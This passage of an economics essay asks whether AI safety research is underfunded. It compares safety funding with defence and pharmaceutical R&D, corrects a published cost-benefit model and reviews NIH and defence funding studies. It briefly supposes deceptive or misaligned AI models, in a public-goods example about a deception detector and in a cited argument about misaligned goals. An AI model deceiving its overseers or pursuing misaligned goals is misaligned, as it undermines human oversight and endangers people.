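| Drug R&D | 290 | 120–410 | 89 | 34–170 |
| Health-industry R&D | 550 | 220–780 | 170 | 65–310 |
| R&D by software companies | 690 | 280–970 | 210 | 81–390 |
| World military spending | 5,100 | 2,100–7,200 | 1,600 | 600–2,900 |

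The ratio depends most on which budget safety spending is compared with. Using the American science and technology budget instead of world military spending cuts the ratio by a factor of about 150. Using it instead of all of RDT&E cuts the ratio by a factor of nearly eight. Moving from the lowest to the highest estimate of safety spending changes the 2025 ratios by a factor of 3.5, and most of that difference comes from guesses about AI companies.

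The RDT&E ratio roughly halves from 2025 to 2026, because safety grants more than triple while RDT&E grows by almost half. Dividing the 2025 defence figure by the 2026 safety forecast would give 77 instead of the 2026 ratio of 110.

The 2026 forecast is still unsettled. Between August and November, Manifund cut its estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million and raised its estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million. It also added the Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund that plans to give about $100 million. These changes largely cancelled out, and the total rose by only 4%.

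Adding the missing funders would change the ratios little. Manifund's table omits the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants totalling $7.1 million in 2025. Including them would lower the RDT&E ratio from 253 to 250. Nvidia has promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research, which would add about $50 million a year.

Unpublished grants could affect the comparison more. But even if all of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving gave across all causes in 2025 had gone to AI safety, RDT&E would still have been about 120 times as large as philanthropic safety funding.

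### Ratios that mix unlike things

The ratio of 5,100 compares donations to one research field with the cost of running the world's armies. In the United States, research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) equals about 15% of military spending. An AI safety figure as broad as total military spending would have to include the everyday work of keeping products safe, such as blocking harmful requests, and companies rarely report the cost of that work separately.

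Lee's ratio of 8,000 to one also uses a whole military budget. It falls to about 1,700 to one when calculated from American spending of $954 billion and the 2025 grants. Lee argues that a ratio of 8,000 makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is below 0.001%. Correcting the ratio does little to weaken his argument, because by the same reasoning 1,700 corresponds to about 0.005%, still far below the 2.1% to 12% in the forecasts he cites.

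The ratio of 550 for the health industry compares company budgets with donations. Comparing companies with companies would not necessarily give a smaller ratio, since drug companies spend somewhere between 240 and 5,000 times as much on R&D as AI companies spend on safety research. Counting every funder on both sides is better, because a laboratory can run the same experiment with a donor's money or a government's.

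A smaller mismatch is that the safety figures cover funders in several countries, while RDT&E covers only the United States. OECD governments budgeted a total of $107.7 billion for defence R&D in 2023, under a definition that leaves out most upgrades to existing American weapons. That is roughly 80 to 270 times the 2025 range for AI safety.

The gap is much smaller when the comparison covers only safety work. Drug companies spend about $24 billion a year on trials and monitoring meant mainly to find harm, 17 to 60 times the spending on AI safety research.

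### Three other yardsticks

Spending per researcher helps to show whether a field is short of money or short of people. The 2025 grants and the British AI Security Institute's $86 million add up to about $650 million in documented funding. That would pay for 1,100 to 2,200 people at McAleese's estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 per person in AI companies. At the same cost per person, the drug industry's $165 billion would pay for 275,000 to 550,000.

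Budget documents rarely count researchers, but grant sizes allow a rough comparison of funding per researcher. Coefficient's 232 public grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. Dividing the entire budget of the US National Institutes of Health by its 56,600 grants in 2026 gives less than $0.9 million per grant. A Coefficient grant may support a whole organisation for several years, so these figures do not prove that safety researchers are better funded, but they give no sign that their funding is hundreds of times smaller.

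Averages also don't show how unevenly the money is spread. In an early version of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese put Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant at $1.7 million and its median at $265,000. A few large organisations could be well funded while many small projects struggle to raise money.

Share of national income measures how much of its resources a society devotes to a purpose. The world spent 2.5% of its income on the military in 2025, or $352 per person, according to SIPRI. Documented spending on AI safety was about 0.0006% of world income, or 8 cents per person.

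Dividing two budgets by the same income doesn't change the ratio between them, so this measure is more useful for comparing countries or years. Ukraine's military spending rose from 3.7% of its income in 2016 to 40% in 2025, while Germany's rose from 1.1% to 2.3%. Countries evidently change this share a lot when they feel threatened, so any one year's military share is a poor standard for AI safety funding.

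Some economists instead set a target based on national income. Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), Stanford University's business school, that spending on AI risk should be at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. An essay called *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* gives his range as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, which is 440 to 2,300 times the documented total for 2025. Three OOMs (orders of magnitude) is a factor of 1,000, so the title is accurate only towards the upper end of that range. The comparison doesn't show whether Jones's target is right.

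The share of an industry's R&D spent on safety indicates how much attention the industry gives to the dangers of its products. AI companies' estimated safety spending in 2025 equals between 0.01% and 0.2% of software companies' R&D. Drug companies spend about 15% of their R&D on work meant mainly to find harm. The AI percentage understates AI developers' caution, because most software R&D does not involve building advanced AI models.

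Figures from individual developers would be far more informative, especially since the share of safety staff seems to vary widely between them. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. A regulator could enforce that rule only if companies reported how they divide their computing power.

### Checking a popular ratio

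Campaigners often compare safety spending with capability spending. For example, Shortform's *AI Expert Warns*, a summary of a podcast interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the claim that people spend $2,000 on making AI more powerful for every $1 on making it safe.

In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023, Russell (2023) noted that eight organisations had raised $20 billion in the first three months of that year to develop AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant respect. This was about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget for the same period. He took the $20 billion figure from a newspaper article by Ian Hogarth, who chaired a British government taskforce on AI. The foundation funds science in general, so the comparison does not measure spending on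 AI safety. The statement does not contain the 2,000-to-one ratio, which Russell may have given elsewhere.

Figures from 2023 can give a similar ratio. If AI investment had continued at $20 billion a quarter, the year's total would have been $80 billion, about 1,700 times the $46 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year. But this counts only one safety funder and treats all investment as capability spending.

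Capability spending in 2025 would have to be about $1.3 trillion to reach 2,000 times the documented safety total. Software and computer hardware companies among the 2,000 biggest R&D investors spent about $733 billion on R&D of every kind in 2024, or 1,100 times that total. Adding the cost of building data centres could raise the ratio, but much of that computing serves customers. A ratio of 10,000 to one would require $6.5 trillion, more than twice world military spending.

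A lower ratio is easier to defend. A speaker on a podcast hosted by Zencastr estimated that "at best" people spend $1 on safety for every $250 on capabilities, and was then asked whether this counted only philanthropy. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 200 to 700 times safety spending from all funders. Investment is only a rough measure of spending on capability research, because it also pays for sales staff and running finished products.

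### How large the gap is

The fairest comparisons count all funders and compare research with research. On that basis, the American military's science and technology budget in 2025 was an estimated 13 to 47 times spending on AI safety research. The military's entire research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) budget was 100 to 360 times as large as AI safety research, and drug companies' research spending was 120 to 410 times as large. The gap is smaller for some narrower fields, such as research on neglected diseases, which receives roughly 3 to 10 times as much as AI safety.

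The first premise therefore holds for defence and drug research, with a gap of between 13 and 410 times in 2025. The gap is probably smaller in 2026, but even on the highest estimate of AI companies' safety spending, the American military's early-stage research budget alone is still about six times larger.

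## How much AI safety research would be worth paying for

Whether AI safety research is underfunded depends on its marginal return, which is what the next dollar would achieve. Budget totals don't show this, and a field with a hundredth of another's budget can still have enough money. The average return, which is total results so far divided by total spending, can also be misleading.

Suppose researchers work on one rare disease and one common disease, with these results:

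| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Lives saved a year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Average return (lives per $1 million) | 100 | 20 |
| Marginal return (lives saved by the next $1 million) | 5 | 5 |

The rare disease gets 1% as much money, and on average each dollar spent on it saves five times as many lives. But its researchers have already done their best projects. Another $1 million would save five lives in either field, so moving money between them would not save more lives. If the next $1 million for the rare disease would save only two lives, its budget would already be too large.

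### The neglectedness rule

There is still some reason to expect more from small fields. Researchers tend to do the most promising projects first, so a field that has had little money should have more good projects left. Effective altruists express this as a formula:

Good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in funding would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar raises funding, so it shrinks as the budget grows.

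An extra $10 million would raise the roughly $640 million documented for AI safety in 2025 by 1.6%, but would raise the $165 billion drug companies spend on research by only 0.006%. If the two problems were equally important and equally tractable, the next dollar would do about 260 times as much good in AI safety as in drug research.

That result depends on a strong assumption about diminishing returns: a 1% increase in funding achieves as much in a huge field as in a tiny one. Every doubling of the budget then solves the same amount of the problem but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. Returns on real research are less regular, and can rise before they fall, because half the money needed for a clinical trial may achieve nothing. A field may also be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it, in which case its low tractability offsets the advantage of funding a neglected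 field.

Under the same assumption about diminishing returns, the best split funds each field in proportion to its importance multiplied by its tractability. Lee's comparison of military and AI safety spending is therefore valid only if the two risks are equally tractable.

### Why companies might spend too little

A better reason to suspect underfunding is that whoever pays for AI safety research gets only a small part of the benefit. Chinese and Western scientists made this point in the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). A public good is something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily withhold from people who have not paid.

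Suppose a method for detecting deceptive AI models would cost $100 million to develop and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. If ten AI companies would each avoid $50 million of that harm, none would have a financial reason to develop it alone. Together they would avoid $500 million of harm, so they would all profit from splitting the cost, but each would profit more if the other nine paid.

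Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, doubted that companies would voluntarily set aside a third of their computing for safety, but thought they might not object "if all of them had to do it" (BNN Bloomberg, *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024).

Companies have reasons to pay for some safety research. Customers want reliable products, and a scandal could drive them to a competitor. Courts can also make a company pay for harm it causes. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for regulators to clarify that liability, partly to give developers a reason to invest in safety.

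Liability is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and nobody could sue after an extinction. If courts set damages at $10 million per death, a company worth $1.5 trillion could compensate the families of at most 150,000 people. Its owners would lose no more if a disaster killed 100 million people than if it killed 150,000.

Some companies have also accepted duties beyond profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. Its directors can therefore pay for research that will never earn money, but this duty doesn't require them to spend a minimum amount on it.

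In 2023, according to Gan, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more computing. If the total grew fourfold in a year, for example, the pledge would fall from 20% of it to 5%.

Published research gives a rough idea of what companies do. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and fallen at Anthropic. But the count missed many posts on Anthropic's separate alignment website. One reader pointed out that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models, so publications probably overstate the safety share of companies'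 research on those models. Publications also cannot show whether the companies spend enough.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes models better products, and the income from selling one model can pay for a stronger one. More money for safety research could therefore bring dangerous systems sooner. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, complains that the careers charity 80,000 Hours still lists jobs that help AI companies grow commercially. One reader of Finke's analysis went further, arguing that the world would be slightly safer if AI companies had no safety teams, because campaigners could then shut the companies down more easily.

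The objection is much stronger against some kinds of research than others. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon adds little to what the model can do, but a method for training models to work unsupervised for longer could add a lot, whatever its inventors intended.

Gan asks what a regulator loses by fixing a laboratory's safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. In the cases he tests, the regulator loses little unless safety work also advances capability. Similarly, funders can commit early to a field if its work mainly reduces risk, but should look at individual projects if some of them may speed up AI development.

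### Jones's calculation

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) tries to estimate the right amount to spend. In his main case, he gives no weight to future generations and asks what people alive today should pay to avoid their own deaths.

He starts with the value that US agencies place on preventing a death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. This figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person ($85,000).

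Jones then assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years' time if nobody spends anything to prevent it. He considers this cautious. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

The third assumption is about how far money lowers the risk, and Jones has no data for it. In his main case, money can remove only half of the risk, and spending one full year's GDP removes half of that half:

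Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent)

Spending one year's GDP would thus lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would leave a risk of 0.67%.

That answer does not fit his own assumptions, because the people in the model would pay about four times what the protection is worth to them. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. The spending lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

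The error appears to be in the units. Jones measures the value of life in years of income, but his equation counts only one of the ten years of spending. Counting all ten makes the cost ten times as high, so the risk must also be ten times as high to justify the same spending.

| Risk with no spending | Best yearly share of GDP, as published | Best yearly share, counting all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
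| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | Not given for this case | 8.3% |
| 10% | Not given for this case | 15.8% |

The corrected column is easy to check for small amounts. Spending 1% of one year's GDP costs $850 per person and removes about 0.7% of the risk that money can remove. If the total risk is 5%, money can remove 2.5 percentage points of it. Removing 0.7% of that is worth about $1,730 per person, so the first $850 is clearly worth spending. Each further $850 removes less risk, and spending more stops being worthwhile at about 8.3% of GDP a year.

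If the risk is only 1%, the same $850 buys protection worth $345, and each further dollar would buy even less, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The best amount also depends on how effective the spending is. At a 5% risk, it falls to zero if spending a full year of GDP would remove less than about 28% of the removable risk, instead of half.

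Jones also finds that spending nothing can be right, though at much lower risks. In his version, this requires a risk of 0.1%, or spending that is five times less effective. He ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero. The average was 8.1% of GDP, but the simulations use the same equation, so that average is too high for their assumptions. In the abstract of the version published as a book chapter, Jones repeats the conclusion that it is usually worth spending at least 1% of GDP.

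### What the first few billion dollars would buy

The corrected model's answer depends on a guess about what spending a full year of GDP would achieve, while documented AI safety funding is about 0.002% of American GDP. The model therefore does not show that a 1% risk justifies no spending. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth billion. The curve leaves out the neglectedness rule's assumption that a tiny field has not yet funded its best projects.

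Jones uses a different assumption in a simpler calculation near the start of his paper. There, a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The amount worth spending is then:

Elasticity × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × $10 million = $1,000 per person

This rearranges the neglectedness formula, with the elasticity as tractability and the other two terms as importance. Jones treats the $1,000 as a yearly amount, equal to 1.8% of what the average American consumes. If the $1,000 were instead spread over ten years, it would be $100 per person a year, or about $34 billion a year for 340 million Americans, which is still around 50 times the documented worldwide funding for 2025.

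The same risk and the same value of life can justify spending either nothing or $34 billion a year, depending on how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. At $10 million per life, an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by about one in 3.4 million. Jones's curve implies a reduction of about one in 8 million, which is too little. Many AI safety researchers would expect a billion dollars to do far more, but nobody has measured the effect.

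*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* presents Jones's results, and one reader asked what he had assumed about "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". That is the right question, because the second premise rests on a judgement about how much research reduces risk, not on the size of the funding gap. The premise is plausible, since the break-even reduction is so small and AI safety still receives so little money.

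### Replies and later models

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's main conclusion but doubts that governments will act on it, because they have spent so little on protection from asteroids. She estimates that the United States cut the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points, at a cost of about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life ten years from now.

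If Americans valued protection from extinction at a tenth of the usual rate, the $34 billion would fall to $3.4 billion a year, about five times the documented funding. But the lower rate may instead reflect government underspending on rare disasters. Chevalier notes that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that most countries pay nothing for asteroid defence but still benefit from it. She expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that takes fewer precautions can also earn more from the technology.

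The estimate of the risk is open to dispute. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists ways surveys of AI researchers can go wrong, including through the framing of questions. He quotes Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI research association, who objected that many of the questions start from an "AI-doomer" perspective. But Lashkari also suggests that people who dislike unknown odds may prefer to plan for the worst plausible probability, which would usually justify spending more.

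He also asks whether safety spending is separate from AI development, since many proposed safety measures would slow that development. He estimates that all AI investment came to about 1% of American GDP, so spending the 1% that Jones recommends as a minimum for safety would mean matching that investment.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a different assumption in work such as Jones's, that misaligned AI will harm people. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals might still have reasons to leave people alone or even help them. If so, the risk of harm is lower than the chance of misalignment, though only considerable confidence in those reasons would justify a much lower estimate.

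Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much larger figure than the corrected version of Jones's model. They find that even at a 1% risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a catastrophe, and they call current underinvestment "colossal". However, they compare a risky future with one in which the payments make a good outcome certain, so their figure is the most that complete protection could be worth. It doesn't show how much protection the next dollar would buy, so it cannot establish underinvestment on its own.

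Gan's model measures the service that AI customers lose to safety research, rather than the money spent on it. In his main scenario, a laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It faces a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of rapid progress. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts that chance to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario, not as forecasts, and the effect of safety research is again an assumption.

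### The call for a third

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on a list of research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". They first published the proposal in 2023, and a final version appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for spending as much as one dollar on safety for every dollar on capability, according to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*.

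Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the fraction. They argue that the stakes are high, that more computing power alone will not solve the problems on their list, and that little work has gone into many of them. They cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. These are reasons to spend more, but they would support a tenth or a half about as well as a third. Bengio and colleagues also admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

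Their category is wider than AI safety research. It includes reducing bias and building AI that reflects the values of the many groups it affects, so a company could meet part of the target with work it already does for other reasons.

The table below estimates what a third would cost.

| Budget | R&D ($ billion) | One third ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from an estimate made in 2025 | 5 | 1.7 |
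| Anthropic, computing only, 2026 | 20 | 6.8 |
| US government AI R&D, 2026 request | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| All R&D by large software companies, 2024 | 389 | 130 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI, as reported in *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026). About a tenth of that $5 billion paid for final training runs, so spending a third of it on safety would have cost more than three times as much as those runs. The Anthropic figure is rougher. Gan reports that, in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. The table applies that share to the $28 billion Anthropic may spend on computing this year. The figure in the last row is far too high for AI alone.

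At $6.8 billion, Anthropic's third would exceed the highest estimate of safety spending by all funders in 2026, which is $4.8 billion. In Gan's model, taking the necessary computing from capability research is cheaper than taking it from customers once capability research uses more than about 64% of a laboratory's computing. This holds even if customers could immediately use all the computing freed when that research ended. A laboratory that uses 73% of its computing for purposes other than serving customers may be past that point.

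A fixed share would place a similar burden on every company, which was Hinton's condition for companies accepting it. But it ties safety spending to a company's research budget, while the best amount depends on the danger and on how much good the next project would do. If a company found a cheaper way to train models, the minimum it had to spend on safety would fall, even if the models were just as dangerous. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether customers are training or running a model, but that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

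Some prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, reject the proposal's premise that AI threatens human survival. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* reported on the proposal while the two were disputing that premise publicly. Someone who agrees with them could still want money for reliability or fairness, but would have little reason to ask for a third.

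AI companies have not adopted the target either. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, Hinton repeated his request that they put "like a third" of their computing power into safety research. CBS News asked the AI companies named in its report what share they used for this, and none gave a number.

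## What extra money did for defence and medical research

Nobody has measured how much an extra dollar of AI safety research reduces risk, but economists have measured what extra money did in medical and defence research. Their results are a first test of the third premise, that more money would produce more useful research. Most of their studies measured by-products of research, such as patents or business productivity, because lives saved and wars prevented are much harder to trace to a grant.

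### Measuring what extra money does

The elasticity of research output is the percentage change in output that follows a 1% change in funding. A simple formula expresses it:

Output = A × funding^β

Here β (beta) is the elasticity, and A is everything else that affects output, such as the difficulty of the remaining problems and the quality of researchers' tools. If β is 1, doubling the budget doubles output. If β is below 1, output grows more slowly than funding, perhaps because the best projects already have money. If β is above 1, output grows faster than funding, which can happen when a field is too small to afford something it needs.

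| β | Output after funding doubles | Output after funding rises tenfold | Next dollar's output compared with the average dollar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change | Nothing |
| 0.25 | 19% more | 1.8 times | 25% |
| 0.5 | 41% more | 3.2 times | 50% |
| 0.8 | 74% more | 6.3 times | 80% |
| 1 | 100% more | 10 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 130% more | 16 times | 120% |

The last column follows from the formula, because the marginal return is always β times the average return.

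β is hard to estimate because governments often fund a field when its science is going well, and discoveries might then have increased even without the money. The better studies use changes in funding that were unrelated to a field's prospects.

### NIH grants and company patents

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such changes in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of specialists, each covering one area of science, rank the applications they receive. Each NIH institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then combines the rankings from many committees and funds applications in order until its money runs out. Near that cut-off, an application's rank had no clear relation to how many papers or patents it later led to. Some areas of science therefore get more money than others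 mostly by luck.

Azoulay and colleagues measured this luck by taking the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off and assuming that half of those in each area should win. If ten of these applications concern cell signalling in cancer and seven win instead of five, that area receives about $3.2 million extra by luck, based on an average grant of about $1.6 million.

The sample covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005. Azoulay and colleagues counted the patents that companies obtained on related research up to 2012, including patents that did not cite NIH-funded work. If public money had merely replaced research that companies would have done anyway, this total would not have risen.

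An extra $10 million for a medical research area produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The average area received $41 million and had 24.8 related patents, which is 6.1 per $10 million. The extra money therefore produced 44% as many patents per dollar as the average, giving a β of 0.44. Other versions of the calculation gave values up to about 0.8, and the highest came from counting patents that directly cited NIH-funded papers.

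The main estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 5.3 patents per $10 million, or an elasticity of zero to 0.9. Other methods give similar results, which makes a value near zero less likely, but they do less than the main method to rule out that the money went to science that was already promising.

Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a funder who counted only results for the original disease would have missed them. But a patent does not necessarily lead to a cure. Even 20 years after the award, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited in the patent of an approved drug.

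The windfalls also paid for proposals that scientists had already written, so they show the effect of funding a few more good applications. That is easier than expanding a field that first has to find new people.

### Defence research and the civilian economy

The military keeps many of its research results secret, so economists mostly study how military research affects civilian industry. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) compared industries across OECD countries and individual companies in France to test whether government research money replaces companies' own research spending or encourages more of it.

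Moretti and colleagues relied on the fact that governments raise defence research budgets mainly for military and political reasons. When a country does so, its aerospace industry is likely to get a large share of the increase and its food industry almost none, whatever the commercial prospects of either. The researchers used these predicted changes in each industry's funding to isolate the effect of the money. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend roughly 5% more of their own money on research, and that productivity then grew slightly faster.

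This is an elasticity of about 0.5, but it measures companies' research spending, not what the research discovered. Military build-ups also bring orders for finished equipment, and an aerospace company that expects to sell more aircraft may expand its laboratories for that reason alone.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) reported a less favourable result for defence. Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every significant change since the Second World War in research appropriations for the Pentagon, the NIH, NASA, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. They looked up why Congress made each change and excluded those that might have had other links to productivity. They then followed the productivity of American business for 15 years after each remaining change.

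Extra funding for civilian research that was large enough to increase the government's accumulated stock of research by 1% raised business productivity by about 0.2%, with most of the gain coming after eight years or more. Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built over the same period. Without this part, the gain was 0.11%, with a margin of error from 0.09% to 0.15%.

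This elasticity is smaller than the 0.44 for medical patents, but it measures the effect on productivity across the entire business sector, which is vastly larger than the research budget. Civilian research makes up about half of the government's research stock, so its elasticity is about 0.06. The civilian stock averaged 3.9% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about $1.50 of extra output a year for each dollar in the stock. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the return at 140% to 210% and conclude that the United States has spent far too little on civilian research.

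NASA's budget during the race to the Moon accounts for some of the largest changes in the data. Leaving NASA out keeps the estimate at 0.11 but widens the range of uncertainty to 0.08–0.20. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* reviews this work alongside Dyèvre (2024), who used company accounts and patents instead of national totals. Dyèvre also found large benefits, and attributed about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to the decline in government research.

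Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting gain in productivity from defence research. However, when they estimated the effects of defence and civilian research together, the margin of error for defence ran from −0.22 to 0.39, so defence research could have done some harm to civilian productivity or helped it more than civilian research did.

Secrecy may explain why the benefits are harder to find, since companies cannot build on discoveries they never hear about. The type of work differs too. At the peak, up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar paid for development, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar paid for basic research, which other people can more easily use in new ways. The benefits of defence research may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

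Part of the conflict with Moretti and colleagues is about timing. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that companies did more of their own research after a defence increase. The stock of private research was up by as much as 85 cents per extra government dollar after about five years, but in the longer run the effect reversed, and the stock ended up as much as 88 cents lower. Comparing industries can also hide losses, because an aerospace company may expand by hiring engineers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

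Neither result shows whether the defence research was worth its cost, because a radar that deters an attack has served its purpose even if no civilian company ever uses the technology.

### Higher pay and reluctant scientists

Extra money can raise the price of research as well as its quantity. Most R&D spending goes on salaries, and training a physicist takes years, so a sudden increase in funding leaves employers competing for the same people. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared government research spending with the pay that scientists and engineers reported in a large American household survey.

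Pay rose when spending did, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others whose skills the military needed. According to Postrel's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get these rises. This makes it less likely that a general boom in engineering salaries explains the rises.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If they are 50% too high, a programme that seemed to buy $150 million of extra research bought only $100 million. Companies without government contracts also have to match the higher salaries, so their own research budgets pay for fewer people.

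This problem should shrink with time. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that higher pay should eventually attract more talented people into science, and that researchers from abroad can fill posts much sooner.

Goolsbee's correction also does not apply to the patent results, because Azoulay and colleagues counted patents, and any money that went into higher pay had already lowered their estimate. But a windfall for one area of medicine is too small to raise salaries across the country. Doubling the budget for all of medicine could raise them a lot, and an extra dollar would then buy less than it did in the windfalls.

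A funder who wants work on a new problem also has to persuade scientists to leave their old ones. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on particular topics. They were much more likely to apply when the topic was close to what they already did, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

In an early draft, Myers estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018). The summary of the published version leaves out the figure but still describes the costs of switching as large.

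Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), his own account of the work, reports that the winners published more than the losers and moved closer to the topics the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. A single round of grants may therefore produce some useful papers without creating a lasting group of specialists.

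Targeted funding can still be worthwhile. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, and their higher productivity may have more than made up for the extra cost. His results come from biomedical scientists, many of whom have laboratories built around one kind of experiment. People with less specialised equipment might change subject more cheaply.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

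Congress provided a much larger test when it doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. A bipartisan coalition had wanted to spread the increase over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 76% after general inflation. Biomedical research costs rose faster than other prices, so the increase was 66% after adjusting for them.

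The table below adds together Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and experienced applicants for the NIH's main type of research grant.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

The number of awards rose by only 19% during the doubling, so a large part of the extra money must have gone into larger grants or other programmes. Laboratories hired more postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates), many of them from abroad, but the number of scientists leading their own projects barely changed.

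Growth in the NIH budget then slowed to 3% in 2004 and zero in 2007, when the budget was worth 10.9% less than in 2004 after adjusting for biomedical inflation. Scientists kept sending in more applications while the NIH made fewer awards, and by 2006 it was making fewer than before the doubling began. Among scientists who won their first grant, the share who succeeded with their original proposal fell from 61% in 1998 to 28% in 2007. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by about a year.

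Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz used a simple model to show why such swings are so severe. In a hypothetical example, an agency has $100 million a year, and each of its grants pays $1 million a year for four years. Existing grants take up $75 million, which leaves enough for 25 new ones. If the budget falls by 10%, the agency still owes the $75 million, so it can make only 15 new grants, a 40% drop. A 10% increase would raise the number to 35, but the agency would then have to pay for those grants for three more years.

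#### Did the doubling produce more science?

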